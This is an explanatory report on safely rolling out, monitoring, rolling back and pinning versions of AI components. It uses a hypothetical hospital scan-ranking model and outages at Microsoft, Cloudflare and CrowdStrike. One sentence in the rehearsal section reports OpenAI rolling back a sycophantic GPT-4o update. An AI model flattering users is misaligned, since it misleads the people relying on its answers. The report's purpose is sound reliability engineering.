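After one day the company can't tell them apart. By the end of the second day it can accept one and stop the other.

The test takes about 490 cases on average if the true miss rate is 2%, and about 430 if it is 1%. The fixed test in the previous section took 790. These averages come from Wald's approximation and are a little low, because the last miss usually takes the score somewhat past the limit. The same effect brings the false-alarm rate slightly under 5%. The test is slowest when the true rate is about 1.4%, taking about 610 cases on average and occasionally many more. The company should therefore set a maximum number of cases after which a person decides.

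The order in which results arrive can bias the test. When the model correctly marks a scan as urgent, a radiologist may confirm it within the hour, but a miss isn't found until someone reads the routine scans. If the company updates the score as each result comes in, the correct cases will arrive first. After 154 of them without a miss, the score falls below −1.56 and the company accepts the version, perhaps on the second day, before radiologists have found the misses. The company should instead add a day's scans to the score only when radiologists have read all of them.

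A version can also go wrong after passing, for example when a new batch of scanners arrives. If the company kept the score running, a long good record would delay detection of the change. After 3,000 urgent scans with 30 misses, the score would be about −9.4. If the miss rate then doubled, it would take about 3,100 more scans for the score to reach the upper limit.

For long-term monitoring, statisticians use a variant called a cumulative sum chart, in which the score cannot fall below zero. The upper limit must be higher because monitoring continues indefinitely, which gives the score more chances to cross it by accident. With 10,000 urgent scans a day from all 500 hospitals, a limit of about 9.3 gives roughly one false alarm a year. If the miss rate doubled, the score would still cross that limit after about 2,100 scans, or about five hours.

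Pausing the rollout and withdrawing the new version should have separate rules. A pause leaves 475 hospitals on a version they already trust, so the company can let any engineer on duty order one and have software trigger one when an early signal moves outside its normal range. Withdrawing the new version from the other 25 is more disruptive and can go wrong. A crash or a high score would justify withdrawing it immediately, while an unexplained shift might justify a pause and a few hours of checking.

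### Filters that blocked good mail

A visible fault can take days to repair. At 09:24 UTC on 25 April 2025, a machine learning model in the spam filter of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began sending legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. Users noticed the same day, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). Microsoft's explanation was that the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Microsoft went back to the previous model, monitored the results and announced on 1 May that the rollback had worked. Until then, customers could write rules to let Gmail messages through.

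The total share of mail going to junk may have moved very little, since most mail does not come from Gmail. A count for each large sender would probably have shown the fault within hours. The scan company should likewise track the share of urgent scans for each type of scanner and each hospital group.

A faulty rule, not a model, caused an incident at Microsoft in February 2026. Microsoft had updated the rule, which detects web addresses used in phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). The rule quarantined legitimate messages, so recipients could not read them. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) shows that the incident lasted more than seven days, from 5 to 12 February. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026) reports that the rule also flagged thousands of legitimate addresses, blocked links in the Teams chat service, and sent administrators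 false warnings that someone had clicked a malicious link. Further bugs in Microsoft's security systems delayed the rollback.

Those false warnings make a stop rule hard to design. A rise in phishing alerts could mean a broken filter or a real attack, and switching off the filter during an attack would be a serious mistake. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reported that Microsoft, while legitimate mail was still being quarantined, attributed the problem to its constantly changing criteria for suspicious messages. One way to tell a broken filter from an attack is to run the previous filtering rule on the same messages. If it passes most of them, and a person who reads a sample also finds them legitimate, the new rule is the more likely cause.

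### Going back to an earlier version

To roll back, the company has to choose a version to return to, and the last known good version may not be last week's. If radiologists take two weeks to confirm most misses, the latest version with full results when version 31 fails is 28 or 29. If version 31 crashes, the company can return to version 30, which ran all week without crashing. But version 30 may have the same fault if the problem is a slow loss of accuracy in one condition. The company should keep several old versions ready and decide in advance how far to roll back for each kind of fault.

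It should then restore the whole package, including settings and data. If version 31 had switched to the 0-to-100 urgency scale described earlier and the company restored only the old weights, the threshold would stay at 80 while no scan could score above 1, so the model would rank every scan as routine. Version 30 may also be unable to read the hospital's records if version 31 has rewritten them in a new format. Engineers avoid this by spreading the format change over two releases. The first writes both formats, and the second drops the old format once nobody needs to roll back.

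The company also has to deal with the errors the bad version has already made. If a version with a 2% miss rate ran for two days at 25 hospitals, it ranked 20,000 scans and missed about 20 urgent ones, ten more than usual. The company can run the old version on those scans and list the ones that only the old version marks as urgent. Radiologists should read any unread scans on that list first. The list will not include urgent scans that both versions miss.

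By the end of the February incident, Microsoft had released the wrongly quarantined messages to their recipients. After an earlier fault, in which the filter mistook emails containing images for malware, more than 99% of the affected messages had gone through automatically, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware*. Releasing everything in quarantine would also deliver the real attacks, so a provider needs to rescan the messages with a working filter first.

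Some consequences cannot be undone. Three days before the Gmail fault, the same filter began to flag legitimate emails with links to Adobe documents. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft fixed this within about two days by reprocessing the affected links. In the meantime, users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak, but neither company could reverse the disclosure to anyone who had already opened a file. A message that arrives a week late may also be useless, and so may an urgent scan that a radiologist reads after the patient has gone home.

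### Rehearsal and the return of traffic

Cloudflare found during its outages that its engineers relied on the network they were trying to repair. The company protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network failure could lock staff out. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

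The scan company's monthly drill, in which 497 of 500 hospitals switched versions within an hour, tests the software but not the people. The company would learn more if it sometimes held the drill at night, with the main login system off and an engineer who had never done a rollback. It should also have the older version rank some current scans during the drill, since a version that worked in March may not start with November's data. The three hospitals that failed to switch need attention because they would keep running the bad version during a real fault.

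OpenAI took about a day to roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update to avoid disrupting the service, and other providers have also had to recover slowly. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the system that directs traffic to many of Microsoft's online services. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) reports that Microsoft 365 was affected for a little over eight hours. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) explains that engineers reloaded settings and moved traffic back gradually to avoid overloading the services behind the system as they recovered. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, users regained service at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, but the company did not declare the incident over until twelve hours later, after more monitoring and clearing a backlog of email. The dates come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

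The company can estimate a backlog in advance. Suppose it hosted the scan model on its own servers, with 200,000 scans a day arriving evenly, or about 8,300 an hour. A six-hour stoppage would leave 50,000 scans waiting. If the servers could rank 20,000 an hour, they would have about 11,700 an hour to spare and would clear the backlog in a little over four hours. At 10,000 an hour, they would need 30 hours. The hospitals' computers should also wait a random time before trying again, or all 500 would send their scans at once.

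### When there is no working version

A component may fail before anyone chooses to roll it back, so the provider also has to decide what the software does in the meantime. It can keep using the old version (failing stale), let every case through unfiltered (failing open), or block every case (failing closed).

Since its outages, Cloudflare has made the last known good configuration its first fallback wherever possible. If there isn't one, each product team decides whether reduced service is better than none. For the bot filter that failed in November 2025, the software would now reject a file it could not read and keep the previous one. If the previous file were missing, the software would let visitors through without checking for bots.

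Keeping the old version is usually best because it loses only the latest improvements. How long it stays acceptable depends on how fast its subject matter changes. A week-old scan model is nearly as good as a new one, while a week-old list of phishing sites may miss most of the current ones. The software should therefore report that it is running on old data and how old the data is, because otherwise an operator could go months without an update and not know.

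Whether a failed component should let cases through or block them depends on how many good and bad cases there are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a mail filter fails for an hour in which 10,000 messages arrive, 50 of them phishing attempts. Letting everything through delivers those 50, and blocking everything delays 9,950 good messages. Blocking is better only if delivering one phishing message does more harm than delaying 199 good ones. That might be true for a bank's payments department, but is probably false for a school. The figure of 50 is also unreliable, because attackers who discover that the filter is off can send more.

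| Component | Keep the old version | Let cases through | Block cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website bot filter | First choice | Bots get in for a while | Real visitors see errors |
| Mail filter | Good for hours, worse each day | Phishing reaches staff | Urgent messages arrive late |
| Scan ranking | First choice | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival | Nobody reads the scans |
| Check on large bank transfers | Good for a short time | Thieves may empty accounts | Customers wait for their money |

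Blocking makes no sense for the scan ranking, since hospitals managed without one before they bought the model. It may be right for large transfers, because a bank can release a delayed payment but may never recover a stolen one.

These defaults help only when the software detects an error. A rule about unreadable files would not have helped Cloudflare's old proxy, which produced scores of zero, if the program detected no error when reading the file. The company has also written rules that require each service to check that its input is in an expected state, and AI reviewers flag code that may break these rules. Such a check could reject a file that suddenly gave every visitor the same score, but it would still accept a plausible wrong answer, which only the slower signals can reveal.

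### Refusing old versions without blocking a rollback

An attacker may also want to roll back an update. Suppose version 29 of the scan software has a security hole that version 30 closed. The provider's signature on version 29 is still valid, so an attacker who controls a hospital's connection could offer its computer version 29 again, wait for the computer to install it, and break in through the hole.

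The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, prevents this by numbering the signed lists of available files as well as signing the files. Each hospital's computer would store the highest list number it had accepted and reject any list with a lower one. The lists also expire, so if an attacker withholds new lists, the computer can detect that it is no longer getting fresh information once its current list runs out. TUF divides the signing among several keys, so stealing the key an online server uses every day is not enough to sign a false version.

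Uptane adapts this design for cars, whose many small computers receive updates wirelessly. One server holds signed information about every approved file, and a second specifies which files each vehicle should install. The vehicle installs a file only if the information from both servers matches. This resembles the separate permission suggested earlier for each hospital's stage. Under Uptane, a file can also carry a release counter, and a computer will reject the file if its count is lower than the one the computer already has.

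The same protection can block a legitimate rollback. If the scan company finds a fault in version 31 and sends out the list from the week of version 30, every hospital will refuse it, as it would if an attacker had sent it. Switching off the check during emergencies would be risky, because an attacker could cause an emergency to get it switched off.

To roll back, the company usually publishes the old files under a new, higher version number. For example, it might release version 32 with the same files as version 30 and sign it in the normal way. Under TUF, it can leave the old files untouched and sign a new, higher-numbered list that points to them. If the files carry release counters, as they can under Uptane, the company also has to give the old content a higher counter. It should record that version 32 has the contents of version 30, so that the evidence in version 30's safety case still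 applies. Engineers can prove the match by comparing the files' digital fingerprints.

A hospital computer that keeps the old version on its own disk can roll back without a download, but it still needs a fresh signed instruction first. Otherwise, anyone who could crash the new version could force the computer back to an older one with a known security flaw. The computer may be unable to receive an instruction, for example if it crashes on startup, as happened to CrowdStrike customers whose machines technicians had to repair by hand. For such cases, the software vendor could let the computer return automatically to one named version, and withdraw that permission as soon as it learned the version was insecure.

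Version 31 may contain both a bad model and a necessary security fix. Restoring version 30 would fix the rankings but bring back the vulnerability. The company can instead build version 32 from version 30's weights and version 31's serving software. No hospital has ever run that combination, so it needs at least the quick tests and a day at the first five hospitals. If version 31's weights are doing little harm at the other hospitals, the company can wait longer. Whenever an update changes both the weights and the software, the company could save time by building and testing the combination of old weights and new software before releasing the update. The people who hold the signing keys should also take part in the rollback drills, because every hospital will reject version 32 until they have signed it.

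## What organisations that receive updates can do

A hospital that uses the scan model needs its own safety case, whether or not it writes one down. It might claim that a radiologist sees every urgent chest scan within a few hours, which depends partly on a model that another company changes every week. The hospital can stay on one version, wait before accepting each new one, test versions itself, keep another way of doing the work, or refuse the component. The scan company has the same choices about the language model it rents to write its notes.

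### Pinning a version

Version pinning means staying on one version until the operator decides to change it. The operator's test results stay relevant because it runs the version it tested. With a hosted model, the operator pins a version by naming it in each request, which works only if that name always refers to the same model.

Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records three changes between August and November 2026 to the model behind the name "chat-latest", and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview model in January 2026 and at a finished one in May.

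A date in a model's name used to be a good sign that the version was fixed, but newer names often have no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" was a pointer to the latest dated version of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. The only fixed version listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also has no date in its name. Operators therefore have to check the documentation for each model.

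A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights under a fixed name the same but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling software, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. Even a fix like this can cause problems for a company that had lowered its alarm threshold to compensate for the bug, because it would suddenly get too many alarms.

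An operator can watch for such changes by sending the same 100 requests every day and comparing the answers with those from its original tests. If a change spoiled 5% of answers, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it spoiled 1%, the chance would be 63%, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad answer.

### When a pinned version retires

An organisation can use a pinned version only until the provider retires it. Retirement terms differ considerably between providers, as shown by OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's notices (collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*) and Microsoft's guidance.

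| Supplier | Warning before retirement | Requests that still use the old name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini service | Two to four weeks in several recent cases | Often go to a different model |
| Microsoft, hosting other companies' models | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Go to a newer model or fail, depending on the type of deployment and its settings |

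The promised notice has exceptions. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in three months, although it had given GPT-5 users six. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements gives no reason for this one.

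Google can replace a model before a cautious operator has finished approving it. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that took eight weeks to approve Gemini 3.7 Flash would have lost access to it by the time it finished. On 18 September, Google told customers that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But about six weeks later it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, as Releasebot records.

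Rerouting keeps a shopping assistant running, but for a component with a safety case, an error is often better because the operator notices it and starts its fallback. When the provider reroutes requests instead, the operator gets answers from a model it has never tested, under the name of one it has tested. Google Cloud, which offers the same models through a separate service, typically returns an error once a model has been retired. Where a service reports which model produced each answer, the operator's software should check that it is the model the operator tested.

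Automatic upgrades can also leave an operator no chance to test the new version first. Microsoft moves many customers to the new version region by region, sometimes before they can get it separately in their region.

Intermediaries also set their own dates for retiring models. Retell AI (2026), which sells telephone agents built on other companies' models, scheduled 25 May for moving its customers off Gemini 2.5 Flash, six months before Google began rerouting requests for that model. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice. The scan company therefore needs to know whose timetable applies to it. Microsoft recommends that every application in production have a named person responsible for its model, a written upgrade policy and a record of retirement dates.

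### Delay, and why it failed in 2024

A hospital can accept every version a week after its release instead of staying on one version. If other hospitals find a fault in that week, the hospital never installs the bad version. The delay does little harm at a single hospital. If the new version would cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.8%, waiting a week means an average of 0.28 more missed urgent scans (20 × 0.002 × 7).

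A delay protects only against the updates it covers. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could keep their computers one or two versions behind the newest release of its security program, called the sensor. The delay applied only to sensor versions, not to files like the one that crashed their computers on 19 July, which CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls a "content configuration update". The file exposed a sensor defect that dated from February, so a computer one or two versions behind in July would probably still have had it.

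TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the outage affected more than 8 million Windows systems, and that CrowdStrike had not put content files through the same internal tests and reviews as its software. CrowdStrike later let customers choose where and when to install content updates, and promised to provide release notes and release the updates in stages. Customers now have to weigh the risk of installing a bad file against the risk of missing the latest information about attacks. A hospital might install new content immediately on its office computers and a few hours later on those in intensive care.

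A hospital's contract for the scan model could have the same gap. If the delay applies to the downloaded package but the threshold comes from the company's server, the hospital has delayed only part of the update. It should ask the company to list every way the rankings or notes could change and the setting that controls each.

### Testing a version locally

A hospital gains little by repeating the provider's whole test. A hospital with 20 urgent scans a day would take almost six weeks to collect the 790 urgent cases needed to detect a doubled miss rate. It can do more good by looking for faults that affect its own scanners, patients and software.

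Each week, a hospital could run the old and new versions on its last 2,800 scans, using a test copy of its reading system. If the old version marks 171 as urgent and the new one marks 280, the new version's threshold for urgency is probably wrong for that hospital. This test needs no diagnoses and can finish overnight.

The hospital could also keep 200 of the urgent scans it would least like to miss, all ranked correctly by the old version. It could ask a radiologist to look at any that a new version misses, and hold the version back if it misses three or more. Rejecting a version for a single miss would rule out most good versions. In the comparison described earlier, the new version was probably better overall, yet it missed 50 of the 9,900 urgent scans that the old one had caught. At that rate, it would miss at least one of the 200 about 64% of the time, but three or more only about 8%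 of the time.

Before customers switch hosted language models, OpenAI advises them to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare their answers, speed and cost. Such tests have become harder to repeat exactly. Many operators used to lower a setting called temperature to make a model's wording vary less, but Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its interface, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers change it. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't report the probabilities of the words it generates, which could reveal a change in the model before its answers changed. Operators therefore have to run each test case more times. They should also keep their tests somewhere they control, since OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026.

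### Keeping a fallback, or refusing the component

A second supplier helps only if the operator has already tested and connected its model. That model may also miss some of the same scans as the first, because different models often share errors. The backup will be retired too, possibly at around the same time. A company that used GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its backup, and rented both directly from their makers, would lose them within about a week of each other in January 2027. Google Cloud stops giving new customers access to a model a month before retiring it, so an operator cannot count on setting up an old model in an emergency.

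For the scan model, the simplest fallback is to read scans in order of arrival. If 100 scans are waiting and the radiologists read 20 an hour, a new urgent scan will wait five hours. The hospital can shorten the wait for urgent scans by asking the staff who take the images to phone a radiologist when something looks seriously wrong. It should practise using this fallback for a day every few months, because radiologists get used to the ranking and managers may cut reading time once the queue seems under control.

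Refusal makes sense when the operator can neither tolerate a change nor prevent one. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer tells Google that its system uses a preview model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes are a serious risk. Google shut that preview down on its other service 18 days after releasing the finished version. A preview was probably the wrong choice for this use, and OpenAI warns its customers against relying on previews for critical work unless they can move quickly. An operator in this position could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. Nobody else could then retire or reroute the model, but the operator would have to maintain the serving software and fix its security holes.

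### What should come with each version

Hospitals can make few of these decisions well without information from the provider. For version 31, the scan company could send a single page like this:

| Item | Entry for version 31 | How a hospital could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Change summary | New weights, with all other files identical to version 30 | Skip the tests of file formats and displays |
| Known regressions | Misses 1.2% of collapsed lungs, up from 0.8% | Warn radiologists, or wait for version 32 |
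| Results by subgroup | 0.8% of urgent scans missed overall, and 1.2% in the worst hospital group | Look up its own group |
| Assumptions about the hospital | Adult patients, listed scanner software, and routine scans read the same day | Check that each is true |
| Rollback terms | Version 30 available for four weeks, and restored within an hour of a request, day or night | Decide whether its own fallback can cover that hour |

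Known regressions are the most useful item to a radiologist, and the one a provider has most reason to leave out. If the provider lists none, the hospital should ask how the provider looked for them.

Notices vary in how much they tell customers. According to Releasebot, Google has announced that requests for its Gemini 4 Argon model will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. Google warned that the new model can spend longer on complex tasks, making requests slower and more expensive, and told customers which settings to review. These details are useful, but two weeks is a short time to act on them. In its notice about the image bug, OpenAI named the affected models and told customers what to retest, but did not give the size of the effect, so customers could not tell whether their past results were slightly wrong or useless.

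### Matching guarantees with assumptions

In a modular safety case, each organisation writes the part it knows about, and a contract joins the parts. Each part gives a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. The parts fit together only if

- the company's guarantees cover everything the hospital assumes about the model, and
- the hospital's guarantees cover everything the company assumes about the hospital.

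A guarantee must be at least as strong as the other party needs. A promise to restore the ranking within one hour is enough if the hospital can manage without it for two hours, but not if the hospital can manage for only 30 minutes.

Suppose the company considers a 1% miss rate acceptable because it assumes that radiologists read every routine scan the same day, so a missed case waits only a few hours. But one hospital leaves weekend routine scans until Monday because it assumes that the model has already picked out the urgent ones. The hospital has about 40 urgent scans each weekend, and the model misses 0.4 of them on average. Over a year, about 21 patients with urgent findings would wait until Monday. If all 500 hospitals did the same, about 10,400 patients would.

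Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because the model performs as the company promised. Someone has to compare the two sets of assumptions. The hospital could then pay for weekend reading, or the two organisations could agree on a lower miss rate and test whether the model can meet it. If they accept the delays instead, the hospital should record that decision.

The two parts of a safety case can also agree with each other and still prove little. The company might accept some misses because radiologists will find them, while the hospital lets its radiologists read routine scans quickly because the model misses so few. Each argument then depends on the other. To get independent evidence, the hospital could have a second radiologist carefully reread a random sample of routine scans every month, and count the findings that both the model and the first reader missed.

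The company cannot negotiate a separate contract with each of 500 hospitals every week. It could instead publish one standard list of assumptions, which each hospital accepts or marks with exceptions, and highlight any line that a new version changes. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. If the registry also held the hospitals' exceptions, other hospitals could learn of a mismatch that one had found.

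### When every hospital waits

Waiting a week to install an update protects a hospital only if other hospitals install it sooner. If all 500 wait, nobody uses the new version for seven days, and then everybody installs it at once. The company's staged rollout does not solve this if the first five hospitals also delay installation, because the soak time will pass before the new version has processed any scans.

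Game theorists call this kind of problem a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a hospital puts the expected harm from going first at 10 points and the cost of a week's wait at 1 point. If another hospital goes first and finds any fault, waiting costs 1 point. If nobody does, waiting costs 11, because the hospital has lost a week and still faces the same risk. With P as the chance that all the other hospitals wait, going first is the better choice only if

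1 + 10 × P > 10, or P > 0.9

If every hospital reasons like this without consulting the others, they settle at the point where P is 0.9, and nobody goes first in about nine weeks out of ten. More hospitals don't help, because each one becomes less willing to volunteer. With only two hospitals, neither would go first in 81% of weeks.

Real hospitals do not choose this way, and some will install a new version just because it is available. But one hospital is not enough to find faults that take many cases to detect. It produces 140 urgent scans in a week, so six hospitals would have to go first to detect a doubled miss rate in that time. They would also have to report their results, since the others cannot otherwise tell whether no faults were found or nobody checked. A hospital would do better to wait for a number of cases than a number of days, for example until other hospitals have reported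 on 800 urgent scans. Such a rule makes the dilemma visible, because the count stays at zero and nobody installs the version if nobody goes first.

Someone therefore has to arrange which hospitals receive an update first. Paying volunteers is the easiest method to start. The company can also reduce the risk by paying for extra radiologist hours, so that volunteers read all their routine scans the same day. But volunteers may have newer scanners or more staff than other hospitals, and too few hospitals may volunteer after a bad release.

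Rotation shares the risk equally. If 25 hospitals receive updates early each week, each of the 500 has a turn every 20 weeks. Over time the early groups include every kind of scanner, but the group in a given week may not include the kind affected by that week's fault. Staff may also forget what to watch for in the nearly five months between turns, and a hospital that is short of radiologists will want to skip its turn.

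If the company assigns the order, it can pick a suitable mix of hospitals every week and ensure enough cases. But it also has a reason to pick hospitals that rarely complain, or small customers it can afford to lose. Hospitals should insist on a published rule for the choice and an outside check that the company follows it.

Combining volunteers with a rotation would probably work best for the scan model. Each week, five of the 50 volunteer hospitals described earlier could get the new version first, in return for extra reading time. The company could assign the next 20 from the other 450 by a published rotation, which would give each a turn about every 23 weeks. A hospital could swap its turn with another in the same group but not skip it. If too few hospitals reported their results, the company would hold the version at that stage.

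## Handling urgent updates

A week of staging does little harm when an update would only make the scan model slightly more accurate, but it can do much more when the update closes a security hole, because every hospital still waiting remains open to attack. Threat filters also lose value with delay, since a rule against today's phishing campaign may be nearly useless tomorrow. But staging also limits the damage if an urgent update is faulty.

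Attackers may leave very little time to install an urgent update. Details of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked on 20 October 2026, and the fixes came out the next day. Kelley (2026), in *Speeding Up Patching*, notes that attack attempts began about 12 hours after the leak, though none ran code on a victim's machine. Amazon had detected an attempt three days before the leak, so at least one attacker apparently already knew about the flaws.

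### Weighing delay against a bad release

Suppose the scan company has a fix for a hole that would let an attacker shut down the ranking at all 500 hospitals. The company can measure the risks on both sides in hospital-days, where one hospital-day means one hospital without the ranking for a day. If it stages the fix for T days, a simple model of the expected harm is

hT + p × B × e^(−kT)

Here h is the harm from each day of waiting, p is the chance that the fix is faulty, B is the harm if a faulty fix fails everywhere, and k is how fast staging reveals faults. If k is 1 per day, a fault has a 37% chance of staying hidden after one day and a 5% chance after three.

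The total is lowest when T is

ln(kpB / h) / k

if that is positive. At that point, waiting slightly longer would add as much harm through delay as it removed by revealing faults. If the result is zero or negative, the company should release the fix at once.

The table assumes a 2% chance that the fix is faulty, in which case all 500 hospitals would lose one day (B = 500).

| Chance of a successful attack each day | h | Best staging time | Harm with that time | Harm if released at once | Harm after three days of staging |
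|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 3 days | 2.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5 | 17 hours | 8.5 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 2% | 10 | None | 10 | 10 | 30.5 |

The company will have to guess h and p, but because of the logarithm, errors in these guesses have a fairly small effect on the best staging time. Doubling h shortens it by only about 17 hours, as long as some staging is still worthwhile. Using the routine schedule for an urgent fix is a much bigger mistake than guessing h or p wrong.

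The model omits both the harm a faulty fix does at the first hospitals and the protection a good one gives them. It also assumes that staging will eventually reveal every fault, but some appear only under full load. If half of all faults were of this kind, the best staging time at h = 5 would fall from 17 hours to zero.

Attackers can study a fix to find the security hole it closes, a worry that Kelley traces back to the early 2000s, and AI now reduces the time and skill they need. Sending the fix to the first five hospitals may therefore increase the danger to the other 495 while they wait.

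Finally, p depends on how much testing the company skips. If rushing doubled p from 2% to 4%, the best staging time at h = 10 would rise from zero to 17 hours. A company that cuts testing short therefore needs staging more, but it will be tempted to skip both when it is in a hurry.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's second large outage of 2025 began with an attempt to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites, that had been disclosed that week. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory and checks it for attacks. Engineers began raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that the firewall could protect more of the customers who used React. They released this change gradually, as Cloudflare (2025) explained on the day of the outage.

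During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of its November outage, but had not finished making it safer.

The tool worked through a rule that runs a further set of test rules. Engineers followed the standard procedure and disabled that rule with Cloudflare's emergency switch, which had worked several times before but had never been used on a rule of this type. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the rule's results and crashed because there were none. This bug had been in the code for many years.

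The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. It affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and service was back to normal at 09:12.

The urgent change went through its stages, but the failure came from a supporting change that looked harmless. The engineers had good reason to think that customers did not need the tool, but that was not evidence of what the switch would do. Trying it on a few servers for ten minutes would have delayed the change very little and probably exposed the bug, since the alerts took only three minutes. In the plan it published two weeks later, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is often useful but rarely necessary.

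### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. On Monday 16 November, a fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some to and from other banks. The next day, an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication was offline. Several officials and security experts blamed the outages on rushed patches to fix software flaws that AI had helped to find. The evidence for this is stronger in the NSA's case than in the bank's.

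The NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" in its statement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance related to PHP (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Clayton was well placed to know, but the NSA gave no further details of the cause (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

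JPMorgan's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system". The statement, which Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, quote, did not mention a patch. That explanation came from other people:

- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA and the banking outages (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*).
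- The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that The Next Web had not verified the story.
- Outside experts called patches a likely cause of the recent disruptions in general, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

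The head of the US regulator for national banks called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident", and the regulator plans to investigate it (Kitson, 2026, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*). Until the regulator reports, it is plausible but unproven that a patch was linked to the bank's failure. Microsoft's outage that week came from a defect that had been dormant since July, so patches do not explain every outage.

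The patches were ordinary software fixes, not new versions of AI models. AI contributed by finding flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a security firm quoted by Reuters. *Why Johnny Can't Patch* (Farquhar, 2026) lists well-known flaws in Nginx, Ruby, Java and PHP from November alone. Forlini reports that Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. Providers of AI components face the same pressure, because the software that serves a model depends on ordinary programs like these.

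If each fix has a 2% chance of being faulty, an organisation that rushes out 100 of them has an 87% chance of releasing at least one faulty fix. If it rushes out only the fixes for the two most dangerous flaws, that chance falls to 4%, and the other 98 can go through the normal stages. A security firm told Reuters that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%, so most fixes probably don't need to skip those stages. It is hard to tell which ones do, but the organisation can start by asking whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected program from the internet.

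### Going faster without dropping the stages

The scan company can reduce the conflict by changing the numbers in the model. The next table uses the most urgent case above, where h is 10 and releasing the fix to everyone at once was the best choice.

| Method | What changes | Best staging time | Expected harm in hospital-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 10 |
| Short stages | k rises from 1 to 24 per day | 3.2 hours | 1.7 |
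| Rollback within an hour | B falls from 500 to 21 | None | 0.4 |
| A temporary shield that stops 90% of attacks | h falls from 10 to 1 | 2.3 days | 3.3 |

A busy threat filter can already use short rollout stages that last minutes. The scan company normally has to wait for diagnoses, but it can avoid that wait by limiting the urgent release to the security fix. If the fixed version then ranks thousands of stored scans exactly as the old one did, the company mainly needs to watch for crashes and delays.

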